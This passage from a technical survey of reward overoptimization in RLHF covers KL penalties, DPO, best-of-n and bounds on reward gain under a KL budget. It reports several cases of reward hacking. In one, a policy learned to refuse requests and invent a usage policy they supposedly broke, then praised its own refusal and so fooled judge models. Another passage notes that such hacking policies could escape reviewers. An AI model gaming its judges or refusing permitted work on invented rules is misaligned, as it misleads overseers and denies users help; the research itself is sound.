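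The later fall does not occur in the simplest models of strategic classification. Gaming is harmless in those models, just as buying unread books makes a child no worse at school, so average quality would level off and stay level. Quality falls only if gaming displaces something useful, as when a student stops studying to memorize test tricks. The exploit in the example does this by replacing an ordinary answer with a harmful one.

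### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now train on comparisons directly. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Any policy therefore implies a reward for each response, up to a constant. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict people's choices, with the same loss used to train a reward model. The penalty coefficient β remains in the formula, although DPO never computes a penalty.

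Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. Their gold reward was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell as KL distance grew. Runs with a low β often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so repeated exposure to the same examples can't explain the decline.

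Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fit about as well as their formula and has the same form as their best-of-n formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rate rises and then falls as KL distance grows than that the curve is logarithmic.

Policy size had a larger effect here. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference and started to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization. This may be consistent with the earlier result that larger reward models reduced overoptimization, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model. At the same β, IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

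### Retraining the reward model

Jury could also revise its rule after seeing how people respond to it. The equivalent in RLHF is to collect new comparisons from the current policy, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and the coefficients stay the same, gold reward becomes

d(a − b · log d + b · log k).

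In the invented example, covering the distance at which gold reward peaks in a single round in four short rounds instead would raise that reward from 0.90 to 2.14.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats lowered the penalized reward by only 0.02. In the first round, gold reward dropped below its starting level of about zero once the divergence passed roughly 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but the gains shrank after the third, and some overoptimization remained.

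The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the policy from the original reference each round. When each round instead continued from the last policy, damage accumulated. In one series, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and average gold reward did not get above zero in the third or fourth. This shows that a better reward model may not fix a policy that is already overoptimized. It is not a clean test of the formula, which assumes short rounds that stop before much damage is done.

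### Language models as judges

In many newer experiments, the proxy is a language model that writes a verdict on each response. As KL distance grows, gold reward falls in some of these experiments and only levels off in others, partly because researchers use different measures as gold reward.

Math problems provide a firm standard for measuring true reward because their answers are either right or wrong. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems. A model three times as large judged its answers and had access to the correct solutions, but true reward still collapsed during training. They note that some recent projects have dropped the KL penalty when using rewards based on fixed rules, but warn that doing so risks reward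 hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a judge.

In creative writing the decline was milder. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with up to 8 billion parameters on the verdicts of judges with up to 14 billion. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on Reddit stories. They tracked quality with Elo ratings, which summarize wins and losses against other contestants. In eight settings, policies trained by judges that answered directly ended an average of 60 points below their peak, and policies trained by judges that reasoned first ended 130 points below. On the usual Elo scale, the gold model would prefer the peak version to the final one about 59% and 68% of the time, respectively. Some of the loss is probably due to noise, since the peak is the highest of some 47 noisy ratings and is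 likely to be an overestimate.

These runs may also have ended too early to show a larger fall. In a separate comparison of penalty coefficients, the lowest β gave the highest gold rating, which suggests that the policies with stronger penalties were still on the rising part of the curve. The surviving records of KL divergence are too heavily processed to confirm this or rule it out, and Raychev and colleagues decline to draw a precise curve from them.

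Their gold ratings are also an uncertain guide to quality. In one setting, 94% of the highest-rated policy's stories began with the same line. The gold model also rated the best policies trained with direct judges clearly higher than the best from the other kind of training, but a different and much larger judge preferred them in only 42 of 80 cases.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest warning about gold reward. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the proxies were smaller judges trained to agree with it. Proxies that gave a score directly produced the familiar pattern, in which proxy reward rose while gold reward eventually fell. When the proxies reasoned before scoring, gold reward instead rose to very high levels.

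The responses showed why. One policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave such responses high scores, even though its instructions included safeguards against manipulation. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where this 8-billion-parameter policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. A plot of proxy and gold reward would have made this policy look successful, because the gap between the two rewards measures only the errors that the proxy and gold judges do not share.

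## Whether KL distance measures effort

If KL divergence is a manipulation cost, it should be larger for policies that manipulate more, and raising the penalty coefficient should change what a policy does. Gao and colleagues' experiments gave evidence against both predictions, though later experiments have complicated the second result.

### The divergence of best-of-n

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the ranks of the responses. Let u be a response's rank, meaning the share of the reference policy's responses that have a lower proxy reward. In a single draw, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The highest of n draws has density n · u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability. The KL divergence is the average log of this ratio. Since log u averages −1/n under the new density, this comes to

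log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 256, the result is 5.545 − 0.996, or about 4.5 nats. Drawing 512 responses instead doubles the work but adds only 0.69 nats.

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, not an equality as earlier papers had claimed. In their simplest example, the reference policy gives a good and a bad response equally often. As n increases, best-of-n soon gives the good one almost every time, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. In the four-response example, best-of-256 would give the exploit, D, 23% of the time. If ties between B and C are settled at random, its true divergence is 1.96 nats, rather than the 4.5 the formula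 gives.

The formula is accurate when every response is so rare that the same one is unlikely to come up twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. For n = 256, the error is therefore below 0.01 nats if no response is more probable than about 1 in 13 million. Most paragraph-length answers should meet that condition, but one-word answers often won't.

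### Why reinforcement learning uses more

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to gain gold reward and to lose it again. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows roughly with log n.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward than when it was plotted against KL divergence. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but later reached a higher peak gold reward. The paper concludes that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much optimization different methods have done, although it gives regular curves for any one method.

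The chain rule suggests why. It splits the KL divergence into two parts. The first measures the change in how often each level of proxy reward occurs, and the second measures changes in the relative probabilities of responses with the same proxy reward. Best-of-n selects only on proxy reward, so it leaves those relative probabilities unchanged and the second part is zero. Reinforcement learning adjusts network weights that all responses share, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others.

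Suppose training happens to make a policy end every answer with a stock phrase that the reference policy uses 1 time in 1,000, and the phrase changes neither reward model's score. The phrase adds 6.9 nats of divergence, more than the total for best-of-256, though the policy has neither gamed the reward nor improved. Gao and colleagues point out that such changes are possible. Plotting results against proxy reward leaves these changes out, which would explain why the two methods look similar there. This is an inference, because they did not separately measure the divergence that affects reward and the divergence that doesn't.

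The training objective does not require this waste, since the optimal policy π* also preserves the relative odds of equally scored responses. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, compare the best policy within a KL budget to best-of-n, with n growing exponentially with response length. At 0.02 nats per token, n would be about 400 for a 300-token response. They prove that the divergence per token between the two policies approaches zero as responses get longer. The proof assumes that each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text and that rewards add up along the response, which is not how most reward models work. Still, the result suggests that the extra divergence comes from the training process rather than the objective. Most of Gao and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty, so their objective did not penalize the extra divergence.

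### Large changes for a few nats

Gao and colleagues also note the opposite problem, that a small, well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence. Models that reason at length before answering are good examples.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates what such a model writes from its decisions to stop or continue. The penalty adds up over tokens, so changing how the model writes incurs a penalty proportional to the length of the text, while changing a decision incurs a small penalty that does not depend on that length. Suppose the reference policy makes a second attempt at a problem 1 time in 10. Always making one adds 2.3 nats for the decision, whether the second attempt takes 100 tokens or 10,000, even though the longer attempt requires far more computation.

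*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in training without an answer key, where a response earns reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. The policy can earn this reward by changing only the final answer. If one in five of the reference policy's solutions ends with the answer 7, a policy that always answers 7 gets full reward, even if 7 is wrong, and adds 1.6 nats of KL divergence. Changing 500 tokens of reasoning by 0.02 nats each would add 10 nats.

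### Raising the penalty

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several KL penalty coefficients. With higher coefficients, the KL divergence leveled off sooner, but gold reward depended only on the divergence reached. A run without a penalty had the same gold reward at that divergence, so a developer could have got the same result by stopping it there.

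In these runs, the penalty raised proxy reward at any given divergence but did not raise gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider with the penalty than without it. The penalty may have suppressed changes that earned no proxy reward, such as the stock phrase, leaving more of the divergence for changes that did.

A manipulation cost not only ends the movement early but also selects households by how close they already were to the threshold. At 0.03 a book, households with as few as 35 books bought enough to pass the 100-book threshold. At 0.04, those with 35 to 51 no longer buy, while a household with 80 still buys its 21 books. If books were free and the shops closed early, the households that shopped fastest would reach 101. The penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiment resembles the early closing more than the price.

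They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, most of which they left at their defaults. Their algorithm, PPO, also discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy, so the policy diverges more slowly from the original model even when β is zero. This built-in restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

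Lambert instead writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance but may require longer training. Some newer evidence also suggests that the penalty can do more than stop training early. Ackermann and colleagues trained models of three sizes to follow instructions and stopped each run early based on its win rate during training. From smallest to largest, the models beat the reference answers 12.8%, 21.7% and 44.2% of the time without a penalty, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% of the time with one. If the penalty were only a way to stop early, well-timed stopping should have done as well without it. But the team searched for the best penalty coefficient at each size, which gave the penalized runs more chances to do well.

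Their experiments with reference resets are a more direct challenge. In a reset, the developer replaces the reference policy with the current policy and continues training. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. The first round ends with probabilities proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and the second multiplies them by exp(r/β) again, which gives the optimal policy for a coefficient of β/2. In the four-response example, two rounds at β = 1 would end with the exploit at 88%, the same as one round at β = 0.5.

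Resets gave higher gold reward at a given KL divergence than any fixed penalty coefficient the team tried. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter model won 78.1% of comparisons with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary penalty. Resets also helped two of the three other models, by 8 and 16 points, and made almost no difference to the third. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to long training between resets, which lets the policy settle in regions where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward and the proxy is more accurate. Two policies with the same KL divergence can differ in quality depending on how they were trained.

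### Training without the penalty

Lambert writes that, as of September 2026, most RLHF still uses a KL penalty. Practice has changed more in training for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Lambert writes that many developers of reasoning models removed the penalty, including those of Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1, but gives no count. Their runs were longer, their rewards were harder to exploit, and they wanted the policy to explore further from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo, and report that Kimi's developers kept the penalty to make training more stable.

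Some developers drop the penalty for other reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the policy and the reference model together exceeded the memory of its two processors. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a KL term in its training objective but sets the coefficient to zero. Removing the penalty may also make little difference. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4% on five sets of mathematics problems after training with the penalty and 54.0% without it, up from 41.5% before training.

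Other recipes adjust the penalty instead. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) recommends varying its strength by subject, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics. It also corrects the popular estimate of KL divergence whose gradient Tang and Munos had criticized. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the penalty came to dominate the objective during training, and the policy almost stopped changing. The team therefore reset the reference policy periodically, which kept the penalty's stabilizing effect while letting the policy continue to improve.

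A fixed reference can also preserve variety, but its effect on the success rate depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports that with the KL coefficient β at 0.3, a small model kept most of its variety on one task and found a correct answer within eight attempts 82.5% of the time. On another task, the same coefficient lowered the success rate to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearsed earlier correct solutions.

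The word-problem experiments of Ackermann and colleagues support their warning about dropping the penalty when a language model is the judge. They trained two sizes of model, either with such a judge or with a fixed rule that checked the answer. The table gives the share of test problems that each model then solved. (The figures for the smaller model are averages of three runs.)

| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
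|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model's verdict | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model's verdict | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the fixed rule, the penalty didn't help, and it held the smaller model back. With the language model as judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems unless it had the penalty. Strategic classification would predict this pattern. A school that counts books needs them to be expensive, but a school that could directly observe how well a child will do would not.

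### What limits drift instead

Even without the penalty, most of these recipes limit how far the policy can move at once by using clipping. A token stops contributing to an update once its probability has moved too far, perhaps by 20%, from its value when the model generated the response. DeepSeek's developers also discard responses that scored below average for their prompt if the policy has since moved too far from the version that generated them.

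Both techniques measure change from a recent policy, so they limit how fast the policy drifts but not how far. If its probability can grow by 20% per round, a token that starts at 1 in 1,000 could become nearly certain in about 38 rounds. The term "KL penalty" can hide this difference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training collapsed without a KL penalty when the reward came only at the end of a task, but that penalty measured divergence from the policy that had generated the latest samples. The result supports limiting the speed of drift, but it is little evidence on whether to keep a fixed reference.

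Rewards for correct answers can also stop affecting training. Many algorithms compare each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, so a prompt no longer changes the policy once every response to it is correct. With a learned reward model, some response usually scores a little higher, so training can continue to increase the reward.

Sampling from the policy also restrains it, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses that the policy already gives. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which reinforcement learning tended to produce a smaller KL divergence from the original model than training on fixed examples did. The divergence on the new task also predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier tasks, accounting for 96% of the variation. They measured this divergence by averaging over the original model's responses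 rather than the trained model's. So KL divergence may be a good measure of lost abilities even though it is a poor measure of effort or manipulation.

Developers can also decide when to stop training by checking quality directly. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models to write stories and plan research, using a strong language model in place of a human expert and a weaker one as the proxy. In one version, they trained against the proxy for 50 steps at a time and then collected about 100 expert grades. If the expert's scores had fallen significantly, they stopped and updated the proxy before continuing, because they found overoptimization hard to reverse. Unlike a KL limit, this check responds to a fall in quality at any divergence, but checking for overoptimization and choosing between proxies used most of the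 expert grades in these runs.

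## How much reward a KL budget can buy

A developer can set a KL budget before quality starts to fall, whereas expert grades show a fall only after it has begun. But the developer has to decide how many nats to allow. Several theorems bound how far a reward can move within a given budget, and the bounds depend mainly on how often the reference policy gives responses with extreme rewards.

### The square-root bound

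Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ (no longer the logistic function). A policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference can then raise expected reward by at most σ√(2K).

The proof starts from the identity for the best value under a KL penalty. With β = 1, expected reward minus KL divergence can never exceed the log of the average of exp(r) under the reference policy. The same is true of any function f of the response, so every policy π with divergence K satisfies

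E_π[f] ≤ K + log E_ref[exp(f)].

Take f = t · (r − μ), where t is any positive number. The left side becomes t times the gain in expected reward. For a normal distribution, the log term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

Every t gives a valid limit, and the lowest limit is the most informative. The product of the two terms is Kσ²/2 for every t, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. They are equal at t = √(2K)/σ, where each term is σ√(K/2) and the sum is σ√(2K).

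A budget of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 2σ, and a gain of 4σ takes at least 8 nats. The first nat can add up to 1.41σ, but the tenth only 0.23σ. The limit is linear in the KL distance d = √K, which is probably why proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to d in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

When rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, the optimal policy reaches the limit exactly. Reweighting the distribution by exp(r/β) raises its mean by σ²/β, leaves its variance unchanged, and gives a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). Best-of-n sampling comes close to the limit, based on standard values for the expected maximum of n normal draws.

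| n | KL divergence (nats) | Limit on the gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound for every reward whose log term is at most t²σ²/2. Such rewards are called sub-Gaussian, and they include all bounded rewards, for which σ can be half the range. The bound holds for any training algorithm, and only a reference policy that earns high rewards more often can raise it. For rewards with somewhat heavier tails, the bound has an extra term proportional to K.

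In these results, σ describes the tails of the distribution, and the ordinary standard deviation can be too small a value for it. In the four-response example, proxy reward has a standard deviation of 0.48 under the reference policy. At β = 1, where the KL divergence was 0.43 nats, using 0.48 for σ would give a limit of 0.45, but proxy reward rose by 0.63. The exploit, D, scores nearly ten standard deviations above the mean, which would almost never happen in a normal distribution. Setting σ to half the range of proxy reward, which is 2.5, gives a valid limit of 2.3, but this is too loose to be of much use.

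The bound also limits how far reward can fall, and it applies to gold reward as well as proxy reward. If gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference cannot lower average gold reward by more than 0.2. This guarantee doesn't depend on the proxy, so it holds however bad the reward model is. This is the best argument for a KL budget as protection against manipulation, but the same budget prevents average gold reward from rising by more than 0.2.

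### From the limit to the curve

The bound alone does not explain why gold reward eventually falls. Mroueh adds an assumption, that the proxy overestimates gold reward by an amount that grows with divergence, at a rate of at least δ per nat. The gain in gold reward is then at most

σ√(2K) − δK'.

K is the divergence of the policy trained on the proxy, and K' is the divergence of the policy that would be optimal for gold reward at the same β. If the two are equal, the limit has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, d(a − b · d). With σ = 1 and δ = 0.25, for example, the limit peaks at a gain of 2 at 8 nats and returns to zero at 32 nats. This accounts for the shape of the curve, but largely by assumption, since the assumed growth in the overestimate bends the curve down. Developers would also have to measure δ to predict the peak.

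Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the upper limit with an exact formula for the reward that the policy optimizes. The optimal policy's gain is β times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the reference to the new policy and one in the opposite direction. In the four-response example at β = 1, these are 0.43 and 0.20 nats, which add up to the gain of 0.63. They present the formula as disproving the square-root law. For normal rewards, though, both divergences equal σ²/(2β²) and the formula again gives σ√(2K), so the square-root law is a special case of it.

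The highest reward available at each KL divergence was estimated for a summarization task and a safety task, using 10,000 responses per prompt sampled from the reference policy. Best-of-n nearly reached this maximum at every divergence. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it even after an extensive search for good training settings. A developer who sets a KL budget from the theory should therefore expect a trained policy to gain less reward than the theory allows.

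### How large a budget the data can support

A reward model fitted to few comparisons cannot identify the best responses, however many nats the developer allows. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias work out how the budget should depend on the number of comparisons, M. They find that the gain in gold reward grows roughly like

√min{log M, K},

so the smaller of the budget and the log of the number of comparisons limits the gain.

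In their model, a large set of possible responses have gold rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these responses admissible as answers. Someone chooses M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come. The reference policy picks among admissible responses without regard to reward, while the trained policy can use the results of the comparisons. They prove that its gain is at most

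σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term is the square-root bound, with the same proof. The M term comes from counting the responses that the policy has information about. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other response, so choosing one of the others yields only the average reward. At best, the policy picks the response with the highest reward among those it has information about, and the highest of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 · log m).

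A policy can get close to this limit if the comparisons cover every pair among √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, this covers 774 responses. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the admissible ones at random and gives the highest-ranked, which keeps the KL divergence within K. The gain is then close to σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when K is large and the dataset is large. If the comparisons are noisy, the same formula applies with a smaller constant, because each response's share of wins still reveals roughly where it ranks.

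The next table uses an invented p of 0.01 and σ = 1.

| Comparisons M | Largest useful budget (nats) | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 |

At the upper limit, doubling the number of comparisons adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the budget, so raising it from 5 nats to 10 would take about 150 times as many comparisons. In the construction with a full ranking, the log contains the square root of M, so doubling the comparisons adds only 0.35 nats.

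Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so a developer cannot use the law to choose a first budget, only as a guide to adjusting one that already works. The model also explains why additional nats stop helping, but not why they do harm. If the proxy gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, then expected proxy reward and expected gold reward are equal for every policy, so gold reward would level off as the budget grew and never fall. Real reward models can have errors that this ideal proxy lacks.

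### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, then paired the responses off into 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

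These peaks were nearly linear in √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The √(log M) fit accounted for 97% to 99% across all three proxy sizes when the labels always favored the response with the higher gold reward. With random errors in about a third of the labels, it accounted for 95% to 96% for the two smaller proxies. Reweighting the sampled responses by exp(r/β) instead of using best-of-n gave almost the same results.

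The experiment is strong evidence that the benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root. A linear fit in log M did nearly as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%) and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two fits are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests did favor the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

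For the four individual prompts that the team examined, gold rewards were not quite normally distributed and had longer tails on the low side, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are not exactly met. The team added comparisons by adding prompts, so the results do not show the effect of more comparisons per prompt. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. The fits also cover the height of each peak, but not the KL divergence at which it occurred, so the advice about budgets rests mainly on the theorem.

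In strategic classification, Jury usually takes the cost of manipulation as given and chooses its rule accordingly. The law reverses this order, since the quality of the developer's information determines how much movement away from the reference policy is worth allowing. A cheap round of data collection justifies only slightly more movement.

### The loss from a wrong reward

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare two optimal policies with the same β, one trained on gold reward and the other on the proxy. The loss is the difference between the two policies' gold rewards.

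When β is large, the loss is easy to estimate. The factor exp(r/β)/Z, which multiplies each response's probability, is then close to 1 plus (r − average r)/β. By the covariance formula, training on any reward raises gold reward by roughly the covariance of the two rewards, divided by β. The loss is therefore roughly the covariance between gold reward and the proxy's shortfall (gold minus proxy), divided by β. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the standard deviations, so the loss is at most about

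(standard deviation of gold reward) × (root-mean-square error of the proxy) / β.

Both quantities are measured on the reference policy's responses. For bounded rewards, the general theorem multiplies this expression by W, an upper bound on the factor by which optimization can increase any response's probability. For rewards between −B and B, W can be as large as exp(2B/β). If B is 1, halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises W/β from 7.4 to 109. The full bound can therefore grow exponentially in 1/β, although the paper's main text emphasizes the 1/β factor.

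The four responses show both regimes. Gold reward has a standard deviation of 0.41 under the reference policy, and the proxy's root-mean-square error is 0.38.

| β | Gold reward, trained on gold | Gold reward, trained on proxy | Loss | Estimate without W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | −1.71 | 2.36 | 0.31 |

At β = 2 the actual loss does not exceed the simple estimate, but at β = 0.5 it is more than seven times the estimate. The exploit causes almost all of that loss, yet it barely affects the measured error. A developer whose sample contained no D would estimate the error at about 0.31 instead of 0.38. A small mean squared error is therefore reassuring only when β is large enough to prevent optimization from making rare responses common.

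Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume in their analysis of reward hacking that proxies are unbiased, meaning that the average proxy over many training runs would equal gold reward. The loss bound holds without this assumption, but their result about averaging several reward models depends on it. If the models' errors are independent and average to zero, using four times as many models halves the expected bound on the loss. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the models share. For example, if labelers use copying as a quick check on accuracy, as Ziegler's team suspected, every reward model trained on their judgments will tend to overrate copying.

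Comparisons can also leave large errors undetected. Suppose labelers compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding 10 to every refusal's score would not change the reward model's predictions for any of these pairs. The model could therefore have a perfect training loss while scoring every refusal above every answer.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a wrong reward without correcting it. Similarly, a higher price for books means fewer unread books, but it doesn't make the number of books a better measure of how a child will do.

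### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

The square-root bound needs the average of exp(t · r) to be finite. A reward has a heavy tail if the chance of a reward above x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, and the average is then infinite for every positive t. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, a policy can reach arbitrarily high expected reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

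The construction picks a cutoff T and makes rewards above it more common, without changing the relative probabilities of responses on the same side of the cutoff. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The average reward is 1.5, and responses above the cutoff average 1.5T. The new policy gives those responses a total probability of 1/√T.

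| Cutoff T | Chance of exceeding T, reference | Chance of exceeding T, new policy | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10^6 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 15 |
| 10^4 | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 100 | 0.22 | 150 |
| 10^6 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.034 | 1,500 |
| 10^8 | 1 in 10^24 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0045 | 15,000 |

The divergence falls because it depends on the log of a response's rarity. In the last row, the log ratio for the extreme responses is only about 46, and the policy produces them once in 10,000 responses. If rewards were normally distributed, by contrast, raising the chance of a reward 100 standard deviations above the mean to 1 in 10 would take about 500 nats.

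Now suppose this reward is the proxy, and gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. By the square-root bound, a divergence of 0.0045 nats can change gold reward by at most 0.095, even as proxy reward rises by 15,000. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The policy here is hardly worse than the reference, but the optimization has achieved almost nothing. The result could be worse if gold reward had a heavy tail on the low side, because a small divergence would not rule out a large average loss.

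Such a policy would be hard to detect. It behaves like the reference 9,999 times in 10,000, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of its responses would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual. Its KL divergence would also be too low to raise suspicion.

The theorem proves that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy and a fixed β, the training objective has no maximum, and the result depends on the path training takes. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which might leave room for gold reward to rise. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget, where making the exploits more extreme would compete with improving ordinary answers.

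They also produced the failure deliberately. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO on a proxy reward, which was a reward model's score, treated as gold reward, plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the response contained the word "the". The program adjusted the penalty to aim for a fixed KL target. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the model's responses contained an enormous number of them, and proxy reward passed a billion. A policy that regularly writes like this has probably moved far from the reference. The run is therefore better evidence that an extreme reward can overwhelm the penalty than that training finds the low-divergence policies in the theorem.

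Best-of-n offers some protection because it multiplies a response's probability by at most n. With n = 1,000, a 1-in-10^12 response stays rarer than 1 in 10^9. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* considers rewards whose chance of exceeding x shrinks like exp(−x^θ), where θ is 2 for a normal tail and below 1 for a heavy one. The reward from best-of-n then grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2, going from 100 samples to 10,000 quadruples this term. The bound is still finite, whereas a KL budget of the same size sets no limit on what other policies could gain.

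A manipulation cost can fail in a similar way. Each agent maximizes r(x') − λc(x, x'), which has no upper limit if the reward grows faster than the cost. This doesn't happen in Hardt and colleagues' game because the gain from being accepted is at most 2. To limit manipulation, either the reward must be bounded or the cost must grow as fast as the reward. A heavy-tailed reward is unbounded, and the KL penalty grows too slowly to offset it.

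### When the error does no harm

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's gold reward can grow without limit as β approaches zero. This holds when proxy reward is gold reward V plus an independent error X, both V and X have light tails, and V has no upper limit.

In the formula for the optimal policy, the factor exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. As long as both factors have finite averages, gold reward is the same as if the developer had trained on it directly with the same β, although the error adds KL divergence.

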